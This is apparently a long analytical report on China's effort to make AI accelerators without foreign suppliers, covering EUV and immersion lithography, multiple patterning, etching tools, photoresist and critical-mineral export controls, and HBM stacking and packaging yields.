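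No chipmaker in open competition could accept such a low-power machine, but a government that wanted accelerators could buy 20 of them. Low power is therefore more of an obstacle to parity than to volume production. This assumes that the machine matches ASML's in every other respect, which is harder to achieve. EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* (2026) quotes the company's specification of more than 100 hours of continuous running. If the collector mirror had to be replaced every 100 hours, a machine running half the time would use more than 40 mirrors a year, and such mirrors take months to make.

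Optics look like the slowest part to replace. Reuters' sources blamed the prototype's lag largely on the lack of mirrors comparable to Zeiss's. Zeiss's capacity limits even ASML's production of lithography machines, according to ASML's annual report for 2025, cited in James (2026), *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output*. Zeiss opened the first new building at its German site four years after breaking ground. A newcomer will probably need much longer, because it must also learn the polishing and coating that Zeiss already knows.

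### Printing fine lines without EUV

A state can also avoid EUV by exposing the same layer of a chip repeatedly on immersion machines. The finest metal lines on a 5-nanometre-class chip (a marketing name) are about 14 nanometres wide, well under the 36-nanometre limit for a single exposure.

In the simpler form of double patterning, the factory prints every second line, etches those lines into a protective film, coats the wafer with fresh resist, shifts the pattern sideways and prints the lines in between. This halves the spacing. The second set of lines must fall midway between those of the first, so overlay errors make the gaps uneven.

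The other method is self-aligned. The factory prints a line, deposits a thin film on both sides and removes the original, leaving two narrow lines. Repeating the process gives four. The minimum spacing falls from 36 nanometres to 18 after the first round and 9 after the second. It depends on the film's thickness and much less on where the scanner placed the pattern, though the factory still needs extra exposures to cut the lines to length. Self-aligned patterning moves part of the work from lithography to deposition and etching, where Chinese toolmakers are strongest.

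Both methods slow production. Works in Progress' *How ASML took over the world* estimates that one EUV exposure replaces three or four cycles of older lithography on a 7-nanometre chip, and that a 5-nanometre chip without EUV might need as many as 100 different steps. A layer with four exposures occupies a scanner four times as long as a layer with one, so the same factory makes fewer wafers. The extra operations also lower the yield, most of all in a struggling factory, as the earlier O-ring calculation showed.

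Heise calls EUV the only economical way to mass-produce complex chips from the 5-nanometre generation onwards. SMIC already makes its most advanced chips, including the one in Huawei's Kirin 9030 phones, without EUV by using repeated exposure, but it still relies on ASML's machines to do so. Heise also says that ASML engineers help to set up and maintain its EUV machines, which are of little use without that support. Chinese factories have prepared for a ban on servicing their immersion machines by hiring third-party engineers and buying grey-market parts.

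### China's own immersion machines

Chinese announcements of lithography machines have come years before the machines themselves. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), the state lithography company, announced an immersion scanner for 28-nanometre chips in 2023, but no factory has put it to use. The best machine it ships is still a dry scanner for 90-nanometre chips. In December 2025 it won a government contract for a scanner with an overlay error of 15 nanometres. That is accurate enough for the old chips the scanner will print, but the error is nearly as wide as the 18-nanometre lines that double exposure is meant to produce.

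A second effort has got further. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing an immersion scanner from Yuliangsheng, a startup linked to Huawei, and compared it to a model that ASML launched in 2008. On 27 July 2026 The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started manufacturing. The next day Reuters's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools*, by Potkin, identified the company as Aishengna, which had absorbed teams from both SMEE and Yuliangsheng. The plan was for about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. Two days later DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* reported that Aishengna had delivered the first five and that factories were starting to test them.

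Five immersion machines could process a serious quantity of wafers for a state that only wants accelerators. ASML ships about 130 in a typical year, but it supplies the whole world with machines for every kind of chip. Suppose that a Chinese scanner ran at 165 wafers an hour, half the speed of ASML's best, was available 70 per cent of the time, and had to make 40 immersion exposures on each 7-nanometre wafer. Five of them would then handle about 126,000 wafers a year, or over 10,000 a month.

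Nobody outside the project knows whether the machines can come close to that performance. Aishengna has published no figures for speed or overlay. Potkin's source said the scanner needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's, and analysts at JP Morgan stressed that high-volume manufacturing depends on yield, overlay, throughput and reliability over thousands of wafer runs. Many critical parts also come from Japan, and late deliveries of them held 2026 production to about five machines. Like the Shenzhen prototype, these machines show that Chinese engineers can assemble a scanner, but not that they can build one without foreign suppliers.

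### Why etching and deposition went faster

An etching machine uses radio waves to turn gas into plasma in a vacuum chamber, then drives the charged particles into the wafer, where they remove material the resist leaves exposed. Deposition machines use similar chambers to grow films from reacting gases, sometimes one layer of atoms at a time. Inspection machines scan the wafer with light or electrons and compare neighbouring dies to find differences.

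Chinese companies have grown quickly in the first two fields. Naura's revenue was 27.1 billion yuan in the first three quarters of 2025, up from 6.05 billion in all of 2020. AMEC's etching machines work on production lines for 5-nanometre chips, according to China Daily's *Three Chinese firms enter world semiconductor industry top 20* (2026). SiCarrier, a Shenzhen firm with links to Huawei, showed about 30 tools at a trade fair in March 2025.

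The Chinese toolmakers Naura, SMEE and AMEC are about the same age, founded in 2001, 2002 and 2004 respectively. Yet AMEC's machines are reportedly close to the frontier, while SMEE's are about 20 years behind it. Neither time alone nor a general weakness in Chinese engineering can explain that gap.

Parts seem to explain much of the difference between etching and lithography. An etcher consists largely of vacuum chambers, pumps, power supplies and gas controls, which many firms also make for other industries. A scanner needs lenses or mirrors that hardly anyone can make. Inspection tools also depend on precise optics, and their domestic share in 2025 was 25 per cent, between those of lithography and etching, which fits this explanation. But these are only a few data points, and the shares measure spending, so purchases of cheap domestic etchers for old chips also raise them.

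Etching toolmakers can also get practice more easily than lithography firms. A chip needs many etching steps of varying difficulty, so a new supplier can start with an undemanding one, and the factory's engineers can adjust gas, pressure and power until the result is acceptable. They can do much less to correct for a distorted lens. Factories buy far fewer scanners than etchers, so a lithography firm gets less feedback. AMEC also benefited from founders who had worked at Lam Research and Applied Materials. Because several foreign firms make etchers, there were more people with relevant experience to hire than there are for EUV.

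The domestic share of China's tool purchases more than tripled in the three years after the October 2022 controls, which suggests that some Chinese tools were already good enough, or nearly so, when factories still preferred foreign ones. Since the end of 2025, Chinese rules have required at least half the equipment in new production capacity to be domestic. The share will now rise partly because of this requirement, which makes it a worse measure of quality than before. In March 2026, SMIC's co-founder and the heads of Naura and two other companies called China's tool industry "small, fragmented, and weak".

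### A few years or decades

Forecasts for Chinese EUV seem to contradict one another more than they do, because they concern different achievements.

| Who | Achievement | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government | Working chips from the Shenzhen prototype | 2028 |
| People close to the project | Working chips from the Shenzhen prototype | 2030 |
| Langdao Silex | Mass production of a light source | 2029–2031 |
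| Experts quoted by Jo | A viable EUV machine | Not before about 2036 |
| ASML's chief executive, April 2025 | EUV technology like ASML's | "Many, many years" |

Jeff Koch, a former ASML engineer at the research firm SemiAnalysis, told Reuters that a Chinese EUV machine was undoubtedly feasible and that only the timeline was in question. The best argument for this view is that EUV machines already exist. ASML spent years finding out whether the tin-droplet method would work at all. Chinese teams know that it does, employ people who have built such systems, have real parts to copy, and can pursue several kinds of light source at once.

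Sceptics argue that China needs more than a light source. Koch himself has said that it would also have to reproduce ASML's vast network of suppliers. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) quotes Ahn Jin-ho, a professor and EUV specialist at Hanyang University, who thinks the announcements may aim to persuade Washington that controls are futile. Ahn also recalls that China claimed a DUV machine some years ago, and has yet to hear of it in mass production. That objection has lost some force since July, because a machine has now arrived, though three years late. Both sides have a financial interest in the question, since ASML gains if investors think it has no rival, and a startup looking for funding gains if they think it is close to catching up.

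ASML's history gives a rough check on the insiders' date of 2030 for a working chip. ASML's first prototype came in 2001, AMD and IBM made a working test chip with one EUV-printed layer in 2008, and volume production began in 2018 and 2019. China's prototype dates from early 2025. At ASML's pace, it would yield a working chip in about 2032 and volume production in about 2042. A working chip by 2030 would require progress 1.4 times as fast. If that speed lasted, volume production would begin in about 2037, and at twice ASML's pace it would begin in about 2034.

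These dates could be too late, because ASML lost years to shortages of money and to waiting for masks and resists that now exist. But for a state that is truly cut off, they seem more likely to be too early, because ASML could buy from anyone, and salvaged parts may be enough for one prototype but not for a fleet. The late 2030s look like a reasonable central guess for EUV in volume, though it could take much longer. Only a first working chip is plausible within a few years. If volume production took decades, China would have needed longer from a working light source than the 21 years ASML needed from the start of its programme. That is possible if the mirrors prove intractable, but it isn't the most likely outcome.

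Parity is further off because ASML's customers are moving to newer machines. Samsung and TSMC plan to adopt its high-NA models, which have an NA of 0.55 and cost up to $400 million, according to Ars Technica's *Top chipmakers embrace ASML's $400M machines, agree to crucial chipmaking change* (2026).

Domestic immersion machines will probably matter sooner than EUV. ASML took about four years in the mid-2000s to get from its first immersion machines to volume production, though it already made excellent dry ones. Counting from the tests of September 2025, a similar pace would put Chinese machines with Japanese parts in regular use around 2030. Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* gives a much later date in its headline, 2038, for a viable domestic scanner capable of 7-nanometre chips. If Aishengna ships close to 20 machines in 2027,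 and SMIC or another customer prints saleable wafers on them, 2038 will look too late.

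## Chipmaking materials and the states that control them

Every lithography scanner needs photoresist, and Japanese firms make most of the world's supply. A chip factory also needs silicon wafers, mask blanks, gases and dozens of other chemicals. These materials cost little compared with the machines, but a factory has to stop if it runs out of any of them. Japan leads in many of the most refined materials, while China dominates several of the metals at the start of the supply chain. Since 2019, both countries have used their positions against neighbours and rivals, which provides some evidence of how quickly a buyer can find or build a replacement.

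### Why factories rarely switch suppliers

A modern photoresist is a resin dissolved in a solvent, with a small amount of a compound that releases acid when light hits it. The factory spins a few millilitres onto the wafer, exposes the pattern and bakes the wafer. During the bake, each molecule of acid alters many molecules of resin, and a developer then washes the exposed parts away. A slightly uneven batch of resin changes how far the acid spreads and therefore how wide the lines are. Traces of metal can ruin the transistors underneath.

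EUV light makes the resist chemistry harder because the resist must produce a smooth line from fewer photons. An EUV photon carries about 14 times the energy of a 193-nanometre photon (193 divided by 13.5), so the same dose of light contains about a fourteenth as many photons. Because photons arrive at random, the relative variation in their number from spot to spot is about 3.7 times (√14) as large.

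TSMC lost about half a billion dollars to a bad batch of photoresist from an approved supplier, according to Wccftech's *Japan Stalls Vital Chemical Exports To South Korean Chipmakers*. An unfamiliar supplier is a bigger risk, and the factory must also retune its exposure, baking and etching to suit the new resist. One full trial takes about three months, the time a wafer spends in the factory.

Buyers have little to gain from taking that risk. If a wafer needs 40 coats of three millilitres each and resist costs $1,000 a litre, the resist for each wafer costs $120. If the wafer costs $10,000 to process and yields 26 working H200-sized dies, each die carries about $385 of that cost. Even a free resist would therefore lose the buyer money if it spoiled one more die per wafer. A government under embargo would accept that loss, because its alternative is no resist at all.

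### The main suppliers

Five companies hold about 85 per cent of the photoresist market, and only three mass-produce resist for EUV, according to TrendForce's *China Pushes Advanced Photoresist as Xuzhou B&C Targets KrF and ArF* (2026). The table lists them and the leaders in four other materials.

| Material | Main suppliers | Share of the world market |
|---|---|---|
| EUV photoresist | Tokyo Ohka Kogyo (TOK), JSR, Shin-Etsu (all Japan) | about 90% |
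| All photoresist | the same three, Fujifilm (Japan), DuPont (US) | about 85% |
| Mask blanks | Hoya, AGC (both Japan) | over 90% for Japanese firms |
| Silicon wafers | Shin-Etsu, Sumco (Japan), GlobalWafers (Taiwan), Siltronic (Germany), SK Siltron (South Korea) | about 90% |
| Insulating film for substrates | Ajinomoto (Japan) | over 90% by most estimates |
| Low-expansion glass cloth | Nittobo (Japan) | most of it |

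A mask blank is the plate on which a mask maker draws the circuit pattern. For EUV, the blank is a mirror made of glass coated with about 40 pairs of molybdenum and silicon layers, and any flaw in it can print on every die the mask exposes. The wafer share comes from Akimitsu and the mask-blank share from Digital Today, a South Korean news site.

The last two materials go into the package substrate, the small circuit board that connects an accelerator to its server. Manufacturers build it from layers of copper wiring separated by insulating film, which almost always comes from the food company Ajinomoto. Glass cloth stiffens the board so that it doesn't warp when the chip heats up. Makers of AI packages depend heavily on one mid-sized firm, Nittobo, for this cloth, and it could not keep up with their demand in 2025.

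Japan leads in photoresist, but Kodak developed photoresists in the United States in the 1950s, and TOK, the first Japanese maker, started work only in 1962, according to Mizuho Bank. Latecomers can therefore overtake the leader in this field, though the Japanese firms could buy and sell freely while they did so. Japan's position has since been very stable. In 2019 the Japan Times put three firms' combined share of EUV resist at 90 per cent, and Digital Today gives the same three firms the same share now. Tokyo Electron, also Japanese, made all the machines sold for coating wafers with EUV resist when SemiAnalysis examined the market, though SemiAnalysis saw rivals challenging the Japanese firms in both resist and coating machines. One of these rivals, Lam Research, deposits its resist as a vapour instead of spinning it on as a liquid.

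The Japanese government controls these firms' exports through licences, and a state-backed fund has owned JSR since 2024. Buyers can't stockpile for long, because high-end resist keeps for three to six months, according to a Taiwanese newspaper cited by TrendForce. A pause in deliveries from Shin-Etsu in 2021 reportedly cut SMIC's efficiency by about 20 per cent.

### Japan's controls on South Korea

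On 1 July 2019 Japan announced tighter controls on exports of three materials to South Korea: hydrogen fluoride, which etches and cleans wafers; photoresist; and fluorinated polyimide, a film used mainly in folding screens. Japan cited lapses in South Korea's handling of sensitive goods, but most press coverage treated the measure as retaliation for South Korean court rulings on wartime forced labour. From 4 July exporters needed a licence for each contract, where previously one bulk licence had covered many. CISTEC, a Japanese export-control body, stresses that the measure was not a ban.

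In the first five months of 2019, Japan supplied 94 per cent of South Korea's imports of fluorinated polyimide, 92 per cent of its resist imports and 44 per cent of its etching gas imports, according to CGTN's *What materials Tokyo put on export restriction list to S. Korea?* (2019). Japan's shares of the customs categories that contain these products were lower in 2018, at 21, 88 and 32 per cent respectively. The polyimide category is the most misleading, because it mixes the special film with ordinary plastics.

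In *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade*, Makioka and Zhang (2024) used data from January 2018 to May 2021 to compare Japan's sales of the three materials to South Korea with its sales of similar chemicals and its sales to other countries. They then repeated the calculation 1,000 times, each time treating an unrestricted product or destination as the restricted one, to see how large a drop could arise by chance.

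Japan's hydrogen fluoride exports to South Korea fell by 96.8 per cent in the third quarter of 2019 and were still low in 2021. Yet South Korea's total imports of the chemical hardly changed relative to other products. Purchases from Taiwan and the United States rose, and China, which had supplied 63 per cent of the total in 2018, kept increasing its sales.

South Korean firms also learned to make the purest grades. In January 2020, six months after the controls, the government announced that Soulbrain could mass-produce high-purity liquid hydrogen fluoride. Aju Daily reported that SK Materials had built a 15-ton plant for hydrogen fluoride gas by June. In September, 14 months after the controls, Samsung said that it was using domestic hydrogen fluoride in part of its production. The government had promised 7.8 trillion won over seven years for 100 strategic products, and investment by four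 of the main chemical firms roughly tripled between 2019 and 2020. But these firms already had chemical plants and customers, and they had to remove more impurities from a product that they or their neighbours knew well.

For photoresist, by contrast, the controls covered only the EUV kind, which made up less than 1 per cent of the trade category by weight, so total Japanese sales barely changed. Belgian resist sales to South Korea, however, rose about tenfold in value in the same quarter. Most of the increase came from a higher price per kilogram, which is consistent with a switch from ordinary resist to EUV resist at $3,500 to $4,400 a kilogram. Press reports named the seller as a joint venture between the Japanese company JSR and the Belgian research institute IMEC, so South Korea had moved its purchases from Japan to Belgium but was still buying a Japanese company's product.

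Japan soon eased the controls on photoresist. In December 2019 the government again allowed three-year bulk licences for it, while the other two materials stayed restricted (Shilov 2019, *Japan Partly Removes Restrictions on Photoresists Exports to South Korea*). Makioka and Zhang found no effect on fluorinated polyimide, probably because the controls covered so little of the category. Japan removed the remaining restrictions in March 2023.

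The study also found effects beyond the three chemicals, but the evidence for these is weaker. South Korean imports of chipmaking equipment from the Netherlands fell by 98.6 per cent in the quarter the controls began. Makioka and Zhang suggest that chipmakers postponed buying machines they might not have had the chemicals to run. But a few very expensive scanners make up most of that trade, so imports can change sharply in a single quarter without a major cause, and the memory market was weak that year anyway.

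Japanese chemical companies supplied some of the replacements through their affiliates in South Korea. Average sales of four such affiliates were 56 per cent higher in 2019–2021 than in 2016–2018, while sales of their parent companies in Japan fell every year after 2018. Makioka and Zhang call this evidence only suggestive because it covers a few firms and demand for chips was growing in the same years.

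Blue Roof Politics' *Two Years After Japan's Trade War, South Korea's Material Industry is Thriving* claims that domestic firms easily replaced the Japanese imports. That is roughly right for hydrogen fluoride, at least in part of the production line, but wrong for EUV resist. The episode is also weak evidence about whether an isolated state could replace its foreign suppliers. South Korea lost only three materials, two of them only partly. It could still buy from four other economies and from Japanese firms abroad, and it kept all its foreign machines.

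### China's resist and wafers

China has had many more materials to replace. Its own firms supply about 20 to 25 per cent of the g-line and i-line resist used for old chips, about 3 per cent of the KrF resist used with 248-nanometre light, and less than 1 per cent of ArF resist, the type that immersion scanners need. These figures come from the Chinese electronic materials association, as cited by the broker Founder Securities in a note that appears in 金融界's *方正证券：光刻材料全链条国产提速 高端品进入规模化交付新阶段* (2026). A 7-nanometre chip can need more than 35 immersion layers, so ArF resist matters most for a state trying to make accelerators without EUV.

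An earlier target of 40 per cent domestic resist by 2026 therefore looks out of reach for chips. Domestic resist has a low market share partly because buyers have been cautious, but that has begun to change. Founder's analysts write that the main Chinese logic and memory makers now adjust their processes to suit domestic resist. The analysts also recommend stock in several resist makers, so they have an incentive to describe a turning point.

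The two best-known Chinese resist suppliers have announced much more than they have sold. Xuzhou B&C, in which a Huawei fund invested 300 million yuan in 2021, said in March 2026 that its mid- to high-end KrF and ArF resists had passed tests at leading foundries. It hopes to mass-produce several core materials for advanced chips within five years. Nata Opto-electronic has capacity for 50 tonnes of ArF resist a year. The five Aishengna scanners in the earlier example would use only about 15 tonnes a year, assuming 40 coats of three millilitres per wafer, so Nata's problem is quality and trust rather than capacity. China Daily put Nata's ArF revenue for 2024 at just over 10 million yuan, or $1.44 million. Even at $150 a kilogram, the average price South Korea paid for all kinds of Japanese resist in 2018, that revenue would represent less than ten tonnes.

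Resists labelled domestic can also depend on foreign inputs. China imports most of the resins, light-sensitive compounds and other ingredients for its resists, according to the same Founder note. Xuzhou B&C is an exception because it makes its own ingredients from basic building blocks.

China is further along in making wafers. Xi'an Eswin, the largest Chinese maker of 300-millimetre wafers, put its share of world shipments at about 6 per cent in 2024, though it was still losing money when it listed its shares in Shanghai in October 2025. Growing a very pure crystal and polishing it flat is difficult, but a new supplier can begin with test wafers and wafers for less demanding chips and then improve, as the etching firms did. Chinese suppliers also have a large home market. China bought about 28 per cent of the world's chipmaking materials in 2024, according to Liao's *Inside China's Semiconductor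 Materials Catch-Up*.

It is unclear whether Japan is already holding back resist. *光刻胶国产替代加速 ArF验证突破引爆供应链重构* (2026), published by 中财网, an investor site that promotes the sector, claims that Japan has reviewed ArF and EUV resist case by case since late 2025, with waits of up to 90 days. Sources at SMIC and Hua Hong told China Daily that there was no ban. Both accounts could be true. If the delay came after production, a 90-day wait would be serious because resist has a shelf life of three to six months.

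China has been willing to raise the cost of importing some Japanese materials. In September 2026 it began to demand deposits of up to 99.2 per cent on Japanese dichlorosilane, a gas used to grow silicon films (Chan and Yamaguchi, 2026, *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against its exports*). Japan is the leading producer of the ultrapure grade. The deposits add little to the cost of a chip, and they give Chinese makers of the gas a chance to win customers.

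### Gallium, germanium and rare earths

The United States also depends on China for some materials. China began to license exports of gallium and germanium in August 2023, and in December 2024 it banned their sale to the United States. Gallium goes into power converters and the lasers of optical links, but silicon logic dies contain little or none. Germanium goes into fibre optics and, in minute amounts, into the transistors on logic dies. A cut-off would therefore first disrupt an American accelerator maker's supply of the parts around the chip.

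Prices outside China roughly doubled for both metals between mid-2023 and the end of 2024, but supply there barely increased. In 2025 China still made 99 per cent of the world's 909 tonnes of primary gallium, and Russia and Japan together made the remaining nine tonnes or so. Akimitsu cites an estimate that existing bauxite and zinc processing could yield five times current output if plants installed the recovery equipment. Western refineries handle about a third of the world's alumina and recover almost no gallium, but on these figures they could in principle supply the whole world. Companies have announced recovery projects in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan, South Korea and the United States.

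China suspended the ban for a year in November 2025, then extended the suspension until 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) notes that sales to American military users remain forbidden. The 2023 licences are a separate measure. Analysts quoted in Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) connect the timing to the trade truce with Washington. Two-month extensions make it hard to plan a rival plant, because the high prices that would pay for it could disappear before it opens.

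Rare earths gave China more leverage. They go into the strong magnets that move wafer stages and robots, and coatings containing yttrium, one of the rare earths, protect the inside of etching chambers. In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets that contain them. Its magnet exports in May were about three quarters lower than a year before, and Ford stopped a car plant in Chicago for a week. China was licensing magnet exports again by July, when the United States dropped its controls on chip design software. In October China extended its rules to some goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths. A month later it suspended the extension for a year but kept the April licence requirements.

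Rare earths are harder to replace than gallium. By Akimitsu's figures, China mines 69 per cent of the world's supply, refines 90 per cent and has about half the reserves. The elements are so alike chemically that separating them takes many rounds of extraction, and Chinese refiners have two decades of practice. Magnets without rare earths are about a tenth as strong, and recyclers collect less than 5 per cent of old rare-earth magnets. Manufacturers can use less, however. An American government estimate suggests that doubling the price would cut the amount of heavy rare earths in certain magnets by about 43 per cent.

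Others have started refining. The Australian company Lynas produced separated dysprosium, a heavy rare earth, in Malaysia in May 2025. Two months later the American defence department bought a stake in MP Materials, which runs the only large American mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price. The guarantee protects the company from a Chinese competitor that could otherwise undercut it.

### Hard to master or cheap to leave to others

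Gallium and EUV resist each come almost entirely from one country, but for different reasons. Other countries used to recover gallium themselves but stopped when buying it from China became cheaper. Only a few firms have ever made EUV resist in volume, so a buyer that loses access to it would lack the know-how as well as a factory.

Supply of a material can be concentrated because few firms have built plants or because few have the skill to make it, and the time since a restriction began is a poor guide to which. EUV resist and gallium both kept their dominant suppliers for years after controls began, but gallium buyers could still get the metal, so few had reason to pay for a plant. Better evidence is whether anyone else made the material before, and what happened to those who seriously tried. By that test, hydrogen fluoride supply was concentrated mostly because few firms had built plants,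 though purification also took skill that South Korean firms needed about a year to acquire. Both causes apply to rare-earth refining, and probably to silicon wafers.

China's ability to make ArF resist is the hardest to assess. Chinese suppliers sell very little of it, despite years of government support. But several firms in different countries make it, and Chinese factories had little reason to try the domestic version while they could buy Japanese resist, which suggests that Chinese chemists can do more than the low sales indicate.

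The distinction matters for a cut-off state because its government can overcome built concentration with money. Gallium would add almost no delay for a state that had alumina refineries. Resist would add more, but how much depends on the lithography machine. Chinese firms can already test ArF resist on the ASML scanners in the country, and Xuzhou B&C's target of about 2031 is close to when domestic immersion machines might be in regular use. Part of the work on EUV resist has to wait for a Chinese EUV machine.

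## High-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging

A state that has the machines and materials to make dies still has to assemble those dies into accelerators. An H200, for example, needs its logic die and all six of its HBM stacks. Chinese firms are stronger in memory and packaging than in lithography, but a shortage of HBM now seems to limit China's accelerator production more than its weakness in advanced logic does.

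### Building an HBM stack

A processor reaches ordinary memory through a circuit board, which has room for relatively few wires. HBM sits beside the processor and uses many more. Most HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026 came from a generation called HBM3E. Each HBM3E stack has 1,024 data connections that each carry up to 9.6 billion bits a second, so it can deliver about 1.2 terabytes a second.

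The layers of the stack are DRAM dies. An etching machine cuts narrow holes deep into the DRAM wafer, and deposition machines line the holes and fill them with copper. These vertical connections, called through-silicon vias, carry power and signals between layers. The factory tests the dies, glues the wafer to a stiff carrier and grinds away the back until only about 50 micrometres of silicon remain, which exposes the lower ends of the copper. A saw or laser then cuts the wafer into dies.

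Next the manufacturer stacks eight or twelve of these dies on a base die, a chip that passes data between the stack and the processor. Tiny solder bumps connect each die to the one beneath. SK Hynix melts all the solder in a stack at once, then fills the gaps with liquid resin. Samsung and Micron use heat to press the dies on one at a time, through a film that seals the gaps as it softens. With either method, the thin dies can crack, warp or end up slightly out of line, and heat escapes slowly from the middle of the finished stack.

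### Twelve layers at 99 per cent

If each layer of a twelve-die stack survives assembly 99 per cent of the time, and failures are independent, about 89 per cent of stacks work (0.99^12). This is Kremer's O-ring formula with twelve tasks, and a small drop in the survival rate of each layer causes a much larger drop in the share of working stacks.

| Success rate per layer | 8 layers | 12 layers | 16 layers |
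|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | 89% | 85% |
| 97% | 78% | 69% | 61% |
| 95% | 66% | 54% | 44% |

Customers want taller stacks because they hold more memory, but even the leading manufacturers find them hard to make. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) report in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* that twelve-layer stacks of the newest generation, HBM4, still have problems with cracked dies and heat. They expect Nvidia's Rubin Ultra accelerator to use twelve layers instead of sixteen, partly because sixteen would waste too many wafers.

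Testing dies before stacking them is the main way to reduce the number wasted. The table includes only damage from stacking, but some dies are already faulty by then. On the DRAM process that the Chinese firm CXMT mostly uses, 85 to 90 per cent of the dies from a mature factory work. At 85 per cent, a manufacturer that stacked untested dies would use about 95 for each working twelve-layer stack. If it tested them first and stacked only the good ones, it would use about 16.

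HBM designs also include spare memory cells and vertical connections, which let a technician route signals around some faults. If the spares rescue half the layers that would otherwise fail, the share of working stacks rises from 89 to 94 per cent. But nobody can take a finished stack apart to replace a cracked die, so one fault beyond repair wastes eleven good dies.

### Joining memory to logic

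An H200 needs over 6,000 data wires between its logic die and its memory, and no circuit board has wiring fine enough. TSMC's CoWoS process connects them through an interposer, a thin sheet of silicon with dense copper wiring and usually no transistors. TSMC places tested logic dies and HBM stacks side by side on the interposer, joins them to it with solder bumps and fills the gaps with resin. It then grinds the interposer from below until its vias are exposed, and mounts the assembly on the package substrate.

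The wires on an interposer are far coarser than transistors, so old lithography machines can print them. Making the interposer large enough is harder, because a lithography machine can expose only about 850 square millimetres at once and the factory has to join several exposures. According to Epoch AI, TSMC plans packages of 5.5 times the single-exposure area in 2026 and 14 times in 2028.

Yields multiply in packaging as well, and the parts are more valuable by this stage. If each of the H200's seven parts attaches correctly 99 per cent of the time, 93 per cent of packages work. For Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, which has two logic dies and eight memory stacks, the figure is 90 per cent. When a package fails, all its memory can be lost. Epoch AI assumes a packaging yield of 80 per cent for Huawei, which would mean that every four working accelerators use up enough HBM for five.

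TSMC's share of about 90 per cent of the advanced packaging market probably has as much to do with convenience as with difficulty. TSMC already makes nearly all the logic dies for leading accelerators, so a customer who packages elsewhere has to ship them and may end up in a dispute over who is responsible for any damage. HBM makers also qualify their stacks on TSMC's process, and a customer that changed packager would have to repeat that work. Intel and Samsung can do similar packaging, so a state that lost access to TSMC would not be attempting something that only one firm has ever managed, as it would be with EUV lithography.

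### Chinese HBM in late 2026

No Chinese company was making HBM in volume in late November 2026, according to Downing's *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (2026). The memory maker JHICC produces an older generation, HBM2E, on mature equipment. TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) describes JHICC's output as limited and mainly for verification and niche uses.

CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, is closest to producing HBM in volume. Digital Today reported that it had aimed to mass-produce HBM3 by the end of 2026. Mujtaba's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* describes delays to that plan, and CXMT has since moved on to HBM3E. In September, Tom's Hardware reported in *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* that trial runs had started and that Cambricon and Alibaba's chip unit were testing the memory.

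The best yield figures come from Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026), which relies on two unnamed people. In October, only 20 to 30 per cent of CXMT's HBM3E was usable, against around 70 per cent at SK Hynix, but CXMT still planned to begin limited production within two months. At a 25 per cent yield, CXMT needs 2.8 times as many wafers as SK Hynix to make the same number of working stacks.

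In testing, CXMT's HBM3E also performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3. SK Hynix began mass-producing HBM3 in June 2022 and HBM3E in March 2024, so CXMT is about two and a half years behind if judged by product generation and over four years behind if judged by speed. The leading manufacturers have started selling HBM4, and Samsung shipped samples of HBM4's successor in July. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50 per cent of HBM revenue, Samsung 33 per cent and Micron 18 per cent.

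Wang and colleagues estimate that about 35 per cent of CXMT's DRAM dies for eight-layer HBM3 work and that 70 per cent of the stacks built from good dies survive, for an overall yield of roughly 25 per cent. These estimates imply that CXMT loses more to bad dies than to stacking, although the paper calls stacking the major obstacle. Perfect stacking alone would raise the overall yield to 35 per cent, while raising the die yield alone to 85 per cent would bring it to about 60. Stacking will matter more as stacks get taller, because a 70 per cent yield on eight layers implies 95.6 per cent on each, and at that rate 59 per cent of twelve-layer stacks would work.

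CXMT's progress in ordinary memory gives some idea of how long the dies might take. The city of Hefei and the entrepreneur Zhu Yiming started the company in 2016 with no DRAM process of their own. It acquired documents and licensed patents from Qimonda, a German memory maker that went bankrupt in 2009, and hired engineers from Qimonda, Samsung and American firms. Wang and colleagues credit Karl-Heinz Kuesters, who had spent 24 years working on DRAM at Qimonda and its parent companies, with supplying the tacit knowledge that the documents left out. CXMT made its first annual profit in 2025, after about $5 billion in accumulated losses, and is now the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker.

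A patient government took about ten years, with foreign machines and training, to go from nothing to fourth place in DRAM. HBM is a further step, but the company already has the factories, so it would be surprising if that step took another ten years.

### Whose machines make the stacks

Stacking uses different tools from printing circuits. Epoch AI lists the leading toolmakers for each step of hybrid bonding, a newer method that joins copper pads directly, without solder, which allows much denser connections. Making ordinary HBM involves most of the same steps.

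| Step | Leading toolmakers | Under export controls? |
|---|---|---|
| Etching the vertical holes | Lam Research (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Lam only |
| Filling them with copper | Applied Materials, Lam Research (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Yes |
| Thinning the wafers | Disco, Tokyo Seimitsu (Japan) | Limited |
| Holding and aligning thin wafers | SUSS MicroTec (Germany), EV Group (Austria) | No |
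| Bonding whole wafers together | EV Group (Austria) | No |
| Bonding single dies to a wafer | Besi (Netherlands), Applied Materials (US) | No |
| Checking alignment and defects | KLA, Onto Innovation (US), Camtek (Israel) | No |

Chinese buyers have taken advantage of the gaps. China's share of Besi's sales rose from about 27 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 45 per cent in the last quarter. Domestic alternatives are new. Naura showed a hybrid bonder in March 2026, and Hwatsing makes the polishing machines that prepare surfaces for bonding. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* also names U-Precision, but does not establish whether the company sells its HBM tools commercially.

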